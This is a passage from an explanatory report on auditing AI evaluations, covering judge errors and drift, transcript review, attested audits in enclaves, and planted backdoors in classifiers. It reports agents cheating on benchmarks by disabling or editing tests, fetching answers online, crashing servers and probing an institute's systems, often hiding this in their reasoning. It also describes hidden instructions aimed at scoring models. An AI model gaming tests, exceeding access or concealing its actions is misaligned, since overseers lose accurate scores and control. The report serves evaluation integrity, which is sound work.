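Llama-3.1-8B never reported compliance in Gemma-3-12B's responses, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them. The reference judge labeled 72% of the responses as refusals, so a program that always printed "refusal" would have agreed almost as often. The error formula can't correct for this judge's errors, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1 relative to the reference, so the correction would divide by zero.

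The small judges mostly labelled compliant responses as evasive. The instructions describe evasion partly by features such as disclaimers and educational overviews, and Bin Safi suspects that these features trigger the label even when the response also contains the harmful details. She hasn't tested this by changing the instructions. She recommends counting how often a judge uses each label, which requires no human labelling, because a judge that never uses an important label needs a closer look.

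The human estimates are higher than every judge's rate, but they come from fewer than 100 rated responses per model and could be wrong by 11 to 15 percentage points. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that judges always overstate harm.

Results can also depend heavily on decisions that nobody wrote down in advance. For example, when a user asks how to steal card data, a model may explain how to protect it instead. Bin Safi decided after the labelling to count such replies as evasions rather than refusals. Under one judge, this raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses counted as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other adjustments, it raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate barely changed.

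*GuidedBench* (2025) is more encouraging and gives good evidence that some judges work well on some safety tasks. Two experts labelled 700 random responses and agreed with each other on 93% of them. Three judges agreed with the experts on between 89% and 97%, about as well as a second expert did. But an overall agreement rate can hide a judge's failure on a rare label, as Llama-3.1-8B's 78% agreement did, so an auditor would still want the separate error rates.

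Agreement can also vary by category. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of one model's responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. Their overall totals were close. In English, neither judge marked any response as "invalid", but in Swahili GPT-4o did so for 94 of 311. GPT-4o labelled 129 of the Swahili responses unsafe, which is 41% of all 311 responses and 59% of the valid ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two figures are 42% and 55%. The rule for counting invalid responses, which a reader can find in the code, therefore changes the Swahili unsafe rate more than the choice of judge does.

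The same paper supports its judge with a human check of 300 responses, in which people labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. These totals are weak evidence that the two agreed on individual responses, because opposite mistakes can cancel out, as they did for the tolerant scorer. An auditor needs a table that counts all four combinations of human and GPT-4o labels, like *SARSteer*'s.

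### Order, wording and repeated votes

An auditor can find some of a judge's weaknesses without human labels. If the judge picks the better of two answers, the auditor can swap their order and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Yang and colleagues ran this test on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest of their eight main judges, and still changed 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones. The usual remedy is to randomise the order or run both orders.

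Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning is a similar test. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and repeated the grading with paraphrased instructions. The order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A reviewer comparing the two English versions would have had no reason to expect that change.

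Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote can add little accuracy. Yang and colleagues' weakest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the correlation between this model family's repeated errors was above 0.94. Sunkavalli also found that repetition helped little in essay grading. One or two calls per essay were enough for consistent scores, but those scores were usually less accurate than a second trained human's.

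Using different judges is better in principle because they may make different mistakes, but the gain is often small. In Yang and colleagues' study, mixed panels did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous about some types of harmful request and still disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

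### When the host changes the judge

Many evaluations use a judge model that its host company can update or withdraw. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 2,377 essays. Every change of model shifted the average score significantly, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two years could mistake this shift for a change in its students' writing. The study covers only essays graded through one hosting service, so the size of the effect may differ in safety evaluations.

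One of the 12 judges became unavailable midway through the study. Sunkavalli noticed because he had each judge grade the same 12 essays at intervals, and this one refused all 12. He also found that regrading 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes. Evaluators could do the same with little effort by storing a few dozen answers, including some borderline ones, and having the judge regrade them before each round of testing.

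When a company hosts both the tested model and the judge, stored answers also help to show which of them caused a score to change. The tested model can't affect answers it has already given, so if their grades change, the judge or its instructions must have changed. *Who Drifted* examines both kinds of change by swapping in a smaller judge and by giving the same judge stricter instructions. An auditor with version records could find the stricter instructions in the code, but not an unannounced change made by the host.

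Even an unchanged judge may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to remove random sampling, but hosting services process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the rounding in the calculations, which can change a close verdict. Running the judge several times on stored answers shows how large the effect is, and the evaluator shouldn't treat differences between models as meaningful if they are smaller than that.

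When a company announces that it will withdraw a judge, the evaluator can have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers while both are available. After the withdrawal, the evaluator can compare the new judge only with the old verdicts and any human labels.

### What open weights solve

An evaluator can download an open-weights judge model and keep that exact version, which nobody else can then change or withdraw. If the software, hardware and settings also stay the same, the evaluator can make the judge's verdicts repeatable. Open weights are therefore the better choice when a score has to remain checkable for years.

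An open model run on a local machine with no randomness will give the same verdicts in every rerun, but those verdicts can still be wrong. Bin Safi ran Llama-3.1-8B this way, and it missed every compliant response from Gemma-3-12B that the reference judge had found.

A newer version of an open judge can also be worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of adjacent versions on proposals for machine-learning research, with every version pinned by its hash. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so a reviewer who read a few replies might not have noticed a problem.

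Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down together, the evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale.
- If the judge ranks the items in a different order, conversion can't work, and the evaluator has to grade the old items again.
- If the judge no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

They estimate that about 200 calls on well-chosen items are enough to tell which has happened. The items must come from the evaluation's own subject, because the same Mistral model easily distinguished between 48 code-review items.

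### Backdoors that testing cannot find

All these tests depend on the judge grading other answers much as it grades those in the sample. A malicious trainer could prevent that by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering its input. Like the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, it would not appear in the source code.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about how well a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model. The first is that a trainer can backdoor any classifier so that someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored and clean models give different outputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of internet security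 already relies on.

The second result is that even an auditor who can also inspect the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the two models apart. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular simple training methods based on random features, and the proof requires stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. It doesn't show that a trainer could hide a backdoor equally well in the weights of a modern language model, although nobody has a method that could rule out such a backdoor.

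A backdoored judge behaves normally on ordinary answers, so its measured error rates on them would still be accurate. But someone with the key could make harmful answers pass. That person would need to influence both the judge's training and the answers it grades, so it makes sense to use a judge from a different company than the tested model. We know of no judge in practical use with such a backdoor, and ordinary errors are a much more likely reason for a wrong score.

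An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that for some simple classes of problems, a user can neutralise a backdoor without first finding it.

### Is disclosed source code enough?

People debated the limits of reading code before language models became graders. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) examines computer systems that make decisions about people, such as which tax returns to audit or who wins a visa lottery. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code, which many critics had demanded of governments, is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

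Reviewing the code is insufficient partly because experts often can't predict a program's behaviour from its code, and no general method can do so for every program. The result may also depend on data, random numbers or other systems. And published code doesn't prove that an agency used it for a particular decision. The first two problems are extreme for a model judge, because its instructions may fit on one page while billions of learned numbers determine how it applies them.

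Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because an agency can use cryptographic methods to prove that it followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. Critics could reply that a secret rule may be consistent and still unfair, and that the public needs to see it to object. Kroll and colleagues accept that transparency is often valuable, but they want designers to make systems checkable from the start.

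An auditor can roughly estimate a model judge's error rates without seeing its code or instructions, by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a few hundred answers. But the estimate won't show why it makes mistakes, so anyone who wants to fix the judge still needs to see the instructions, the parser and the fallback rules.

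## What do records of actual runs show that code does not?

Transcripts show how the tested models reached their answers, which an auditor can't learn from reading an evaluation's code or measuring its judge's error rates. A model that passes a programming task may have fixed the bug itself or copied someone else's fix. The tests pass either way, so someone has to read the transcript to tell which happened.

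### What a transcript contains and how people examine it

An agent's transcript holds its instructions, messages, tool calls and results, as well as the model's reasoning if the developer makes it available. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the log also include the grader's input, instructions and decision, because the grading may be at fault.

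Some of these records are far too long to read in full. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single run in which an agent wrote a research paper, delegated work to other agents 79 times and generated almost 13 million tokens. Reviewers therefore combine several methods. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, demonstrate them on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, after a model scored unexpectedly low:

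1. **Sampling.** They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". Reviewers can sample at random or look for odd cases, such as very quick successes and runs that hit a limit.
2. **Keyword search.** They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in many different words.
3. **Model-assisted search.** A language model read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
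4. **Human confirmation.** A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and the model chose the same category for 99% of them.

After studying these results, the team widened one category and tested the new version on the same transcripts, so the second test is weaker evidence of how well it would work on new transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise setting aside some labelled transcripts for the final check. Refusals are easier to recognise than a subtle shortcut, so we shouldn't expect 99% for every kind of search.

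### What failures and refusals suggest

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because something prevented it from using the skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of them. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. But on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, agents also met obstacles in 28% of the tasks where they had some success, so an obstacle doesn't always explain a failure.

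Some failures came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the agent program told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark counted the explanation as an answer.

If nearly every model fails a task, and the better models fail it more often, the task may be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to begin an audit of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Model judges then compared the transcripts with the official answers, and the researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

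This benchmark is usually scored by the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all of several attempts, here five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the models had completed only about 1.6% of the removed tasks this reliably, so removing that half of the benchmark was bound to nearly double the score. The new score is a better measure of performance on fair tasks, but the models might also have failed repaired versions of the 25 removed tasks.

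A refusal suggests that the score partly measures willingness. The scorer gives zero both to a model that can't break into a server and to one that won't try, so an evaluator who treats every zero as inability will underestimate what the second model could do for an attacker. Refusals can also be hard to distinguish from broken tasks. Dubois and colleagues count an agent as refusing indirectly if it gives up and calls the challenge unsolvable, but the agent may be right. A reviewer can check by running the reference solution in the same environment.

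### Successes that the task did not intend

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a search tool built from language models to look for suspicious successes in its old transcripts, and had people confirm every successful case it reported. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its authors implemented it. The counts below come from CAISI's description of the examples.

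| Benchmark | What the agents did | Confirmed cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | Count not stated, several models | 4.8% |

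CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install packages. In some runs, o3 also used it to read newer versions of the benchmark's software projects, which already contained the fixes. It either fetched the code from GitHub or installed the latest version of the library and read its source. A reviewer of the configuration alone would have seen only that internet access was allowed, for a good reason.

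Even without internet access, an agent may be able to find the fix in its copy of the project's Git repository, which can include commits made after the fault was reported. Other users of SWE-bench Verified had caught agents searching that history for the fix. CAISI found that Opus 4 read later commits, but never the official fix for its own task.

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. Some tasks count as solved when the server stops responding. GPT-4o achieved this by sending the server endless random data, which requires no knowledge of the vulnerability.

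On SWE-bench Verified, counting the confirmed cases as failures would lower o4-mini's score by about one percentage point and o3's by 0.4. On CVE-Bench, it would lower the average success rate across all the logs by 4.8 points. CAISI calls these shares lower bounds because its tool may have missed cases. The effect can be much larger elsewhere. NIST reports a test by Scale AI in which blocking access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are hosted, lowered performance by about 15%.

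CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents may install packages and visit approved sites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also describes changes to its prompt wording. The old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up additional details about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the target's source code fair. The new prompt permits the download and states that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the search tool, because the models doing the search had also had to infer the rules.

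The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's review found eight cases in which an AssistantBench agent came across the official answer, on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent did not use the answer, so a reviewer has to read what the agent did after finding it before calling a run invalid.

The team's most serious discovery was that the prompt of an agent program supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark's own test items. Comparing the prompt with the test set could have revealed this, but the team noticed it only in the transcripts, after paying for the runs. They then excluded that program's results.

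### Attempts are more common than successes

CAISI saw many attempts that failed. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring program restores the original tests before grading. The transcripts show that this safeguard is necessary, which someone reading the code might doubt.

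AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a 2026 study of cheating attempts in the institute's own hacking tests. An automated monitor examined 475 runs from each of five models. The rate of flagged runs ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These percentages can't be compared with CAISI's, which count only successful cheating. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published figures.

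In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In a table of scores, the faulty task would have appeared only as a zero, like any other task the model failed.

Some benchmarks now require entrants to submit transcripts. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires them for every passing run and assigns zero to any run that exploited a loophole. These rules protect against inflated scores, but reviewers who receive only passing runs can't find tasks that unfairly fail good models.

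### How many transcripts are enough?

The full Inspect Evals checklist lets contributors limit their transcript analysis to a random sample of 100. If a fault affects a share *p* of runs and a reviewer picks *n* runs independently at random, the chance that none contains the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for several values of *p*, including three from CAISI's study.

| Share of runs affected | Chance that 100 transcripts miss it | Transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
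|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (CVE-Bench) | 0.7% | 61 |
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.2% (SWE-bench Verified, grader exploits) | 82% | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% (SWE-bench Verified, newer code) | 90% | About 3,000 |

A random sample of 100 transcripts will usually reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Even for o4-mini, which had five bad passes in 498 runs (1%), a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would have missed all five about a third of the time.

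The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* tested its detector on 53 hand-labelled transcripts, and the detector caught 29 of the 38 (76%) in which the agent had copied an answer from a source. At that rate, the chance of reading 100 transcripts and missing a fault that occurs in 3% of them doubles to about 10%.

Which runs the reviewer reads also matters. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks with ten runs each, and one task is broken. A reviewer who has time to read 100 runs will miss the broken task 90% of the time by reading all ten runs of ten random tasks, but is certain to include it by reading one run of every task.

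Inspect Evals requires a fault report to include logs. Because the reporter chooses logs that contain the fault, they show that it can happen but not how often. To estimate how much the fault changed a score, the maintainers still need to check a random sample of runs or search all of them.

### Limits of the record

A model's stated reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it did something. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the action as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

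*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt to exploit the test only if the agent's commands show that purpose. Its reviewers may use the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never require it, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) considers intent, but it has a separate label for unearned passes that lack enough evidence of deliberate cheating. This distinction is sensible because an unearned pass inflates the score whatever the model intended.

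Logs can also be incomplete. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared its model judge's verdicts with those of another benchmark's auditors on 90 runs. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data was not in the record, so a better judge would have missed it too. Other records can fill some of these gaps. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026 came when its security team noticed unusual data traffic leaving its research systems.

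A log may be wrong even if it looks complete, as with the Inspect fault that let logged messages change. A person can also edit a log before sharing it. Publishing a fingerprint of the log at the time of the run would expose later edits, but it would not show whether the log was accurate to begin with.

Sharing transcripts can compromise a test, because they contain the questions and often the answers. Developers may train on them, or an agent with internet access may find them during a later test. But sharing also lets outsiders investigate problems. SWE-bench publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, so users could check how far the Git-history loophole had affected the results. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of the test and keep the rest hidden. Kirgis and colleagues favour removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled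 access. If too much is removed, though, reviewers may not see an agent's full instructions, which they need to decide whether it broke the rules.

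## Can a score be checked when the model or test data is private?

Publishing test questions involves the same trade-off as sharing transcripts. Developers may train on public questions, sometimes by accident because they collect training text from the web. But outsiders can't check for faults in secret questions, such as most of FrontierMath's.

The tested model is often secret too. A developer that doesn't release a model's weights usually gives outside testers an API, a service that receives prompts and returns answers, so the testers have to send their secret questions to the company that isn't supposed to see them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on this problem by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, and 29 co-authors. They know of no developer that has ever given a leading model's weights to an outside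 evaluator to protect a benchmark.

### Four ways to release a test

| Arrangement | Who can check the questions and answer keys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Developers can train on the questions |
| Public sample, hidden remainder | Anyone for the sample, only the owner for the rest | The sample may be better than the rest |
| Access for a named auditor | The auditor | Everyone else has to trust the auditor |
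| Delayed release | The owner at first, anyone later | Faults may come to light after people have used the score |

Even a fully published test can make memorisation harder. *VERA-MH* (2026), an open benchmark for AI in mental health, generates new conversations for every run. But the simulated users have fixed profiles, so a developer could still tune a model to them. *VERA-MH* also warns that developers can cherry-pick results if no independent body verifies the code version and settings.

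A public sample is informative only if the owner chose it at random. If an owner publishes 50 random questions out of 1,000 and reviewers find no faults, the fault rate in the whole set could still be as high as about 6%. If the owner picked the 50 best questions, reviewers learn almost nothing about the rest. A random sample also helps detect training on the public questions. A model that scores 80% on 500 public questions and 70% on 500 hidden ones from the same pool was probably trained on some of the public ones, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

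An owner who plans to release the test questions later can publish a fingerprint of the test file on the day of the test. Once the questions are released, readers can confirm that nobody has changed them since and rescore any answers the evaluator kept.

A named auditor sees more than the public, but usually only what the audited company allows. In August 2026, METR published an independent review of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to MINT Research, the reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so the review gives a good account of what happened but contains little about its cause.

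It is unclear how much hiding the questions helps. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a study of 60 benchmarks, half of which were saturated, meaning roughly that they no longer separated the best models. Keeping the test set private gave no robust protection against saturation, and a benchmark's age and size mattered more. Honest progress also saturates benchmarks, so this doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent cheating, but it gives owners little reason to expect that hiding a benchmark will keep it useful for longer.

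Hidden tests may also improve developers' incentives. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a game-theoretic argument for randomised private benchmarks, in which a developer that doesn't know what the test will contain does best by improving its model broadly. The argument assumes that the hidden test is sound, which outsiders can't check.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

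*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for two parties who distrust each other to run a test together. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also computes a fingerprint of the software loaded in the enclave and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hardware vendor's public key.

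An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. An attestation confirms that the key belongs to an enclave running that image.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the model, and the auditor sends the code and data, all encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
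4. The enclave decrypts and fingerprints the files, then runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the enclave.
5. The enclave releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the data. Both go into a public log.

If a laboratory secretly edited the scorer, the scorer's fingerprint would change, and anyone who knows the approved fingerprint would notice. After the audit, a user can talk to the model in another enclave, which checks that the model's fingerprint matches that of the audited model and signs each reply. This prevents a company from having one model audited and serving another.

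The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which measures toxic answers. Because the enclave had little memory and no graphics processor (GPU), they compressed the model by storing its weights at lower precision. They compared this setup with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

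| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary quality (0–1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in the table show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect enclaves that include a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

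The enclave can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the original and rely on the audit of the compressed version. However, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because of its lower precision.

### What the parties still have to trust

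The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept messages between the parties, or who control the machine and can copy its memory. It isn't meant to stop someone from blocking the audit. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon for the prototype. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by deducing secrets from encrypted memory or by giving a processor false information about where its memory is. Attestations identify the enclave's firmware and software image, so the parties can reject versions with known weaknesses.

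The parties could also repeat the audit on hardware from several vendors, so readers could rely on whichever vendor they trust. But this would make a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to expose the model or the questions.

If the audit code is secret, the public also has to trust the regulator. Anyone can rebuild and inspect the enclave's base software, but outsiders see only a fingerprint of the audit code. They can use it to confirm that the approved code ran, but they can't judge whether the regulator should have approved that code.

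### The first test of a commercial model

In 2026 Google let a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a similar way. AVERI, founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, used previously unused prompts from the hidden part of AILuminate. The model and the encrypted prompts were loaded into an enclave on Google's cloud that included a GPU. AVERI calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary language model, meaning that Google didn't see the prompts and AVERI didn't see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a second evaluation with its own prompts.

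Both sides also had code they wanted to hide. According to MINT Research, the design lets each side redact parts of its code, and a program confirms that the redacted parts call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can approve code it can't read because that code has no way to send the prompts out.

In the pilot, adapting all of Gemini's code to this scheme was too much work, so AVERI went ahead knowing that some of the code would be neither inspected nor automatically checked. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google somewhat, but much less than if it had sent the prompts through an API.

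Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements for this type of GPU, and say that most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on one GPU, but the largest models need many. The team's next goal is enclaves that span several machines.

AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The pilot showed that a developer and an evaluator can protect their secrets from each other, but the public has no result to check.

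### A signed result can still be wrong

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding proposals. Each applicant's result would come with a signed record of the submission, the model, the scoring criteria and the output. According to Bicakci, this proves that the declared model applied the declared criteria to the declared text and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not that the score is fair or scientifically correct.

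The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues illustrates the difference. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% excluding the roughly one-tenth of answers that the program couldn't parse. An enclave would sign either number, so somebody has to read the scorer and some of the answers to decide which is the better measure.

An enclave also can't prove that its input data is correct. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, an attestation can prove which answer key the scorer used, but not that the key is correct.

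A developer can also choose which signed results to publish. The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in the prototype's three setups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the model's answers. A developer could therefore run an attested audit ten times and publish only the best score, which would still have a valid signature. This kind of selection does happen. MINT Research cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 model variants before it released Llama 4. A public log would expose the practice only if it recorded every audit that started, including those whose results the developer didn't publish.

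Releasing only one overall result limits what malicious audit code can reveal about the model, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for suspicious questions with the statistics of Truong and colleagues or reading transcripts for signs of cheating. The auditor should do this work before the audit code is final, using models whose answers are not secret.

If the scorer is a model judge, the tested model may also manipulate it through its output. Bicakci worries about applicants who hide instructions to the scoring model in their proposals, such as a request in white text for the maximum score. His design removes hidden text before scoring and records what it finds. An attested evaluation with a model judge needs a similar precaution, because the signature would still be valid if the judge were fooled.

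### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical alternative to the enclave, lets someone prove that a computation produced a particular result without revealing its secret inputs. A developer would first publish a fingerprint of its model, which commits it to those exact weights. It would then run the test and generate a proof that this model, with this scorer and these questions, gives the announced score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking typically takes much less computation than rerunning the test. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust Amazon, Google or a chip maker.

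The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, report from earlier work that the best proof systems need thousands of times as much computation as running the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the overhead can reach 15 minutes per token. At that rate, proving one-token answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take about 146 days on one such system. Proving the output of an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task is far from practical, and if another model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that model's computation too.

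Bicakci also thinks these proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, and expects them to become practical only in the medium to long term. Computing directly on encrypted data could also work in principle, but he says it is several orders of magnitude too slow.

Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE, a lower-overhead compromise for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model. The company runs the model at nearly full speed on ordinary hardware and records fingerprints of the intermediate results at regular points. The customer later picks some sections of the computation at random, and an enclave repeats only those sections and compares the results. Each section is small enough to fit in the enclave even when the whole model is too large.

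Like a random sample of transcripts, this check is much better at catching widespread cheating than at catching a single change. The customer can increase the chance of detection by checking more sections or repeating the audit.

For now, enclaves are the only one of these methods that people have used to test a commercial model, and zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to small models such as simple classifiers.

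### What should evaluators disclose?

Most evaluations have neither an enclave nor a proof, so readers depend on what the evaluator writes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of information to publish with an audit's results. Evaluators should report six features of the audit, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers drew up the list from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each feature. A report got 0 for leaving a feature out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it fully.

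| Feature | What the evaluator should report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see of the model, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
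| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

Access and integrity scored lowest, although readers need them most when they can't check a result themselves. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on integrity, and all three came from developers describing their own models. The reports from outside evaluators, such as the UK institute and METR, scored zero on integrity. These scores measure only how much a report discloses, so one that discloses and justifies having no independent review gets full marks for review. The sample is also old, and reporting may have improved since.

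AVERI is a good example of how to disclose financial ties to AI companies. Brundage said publicly that AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind, and names the donors.

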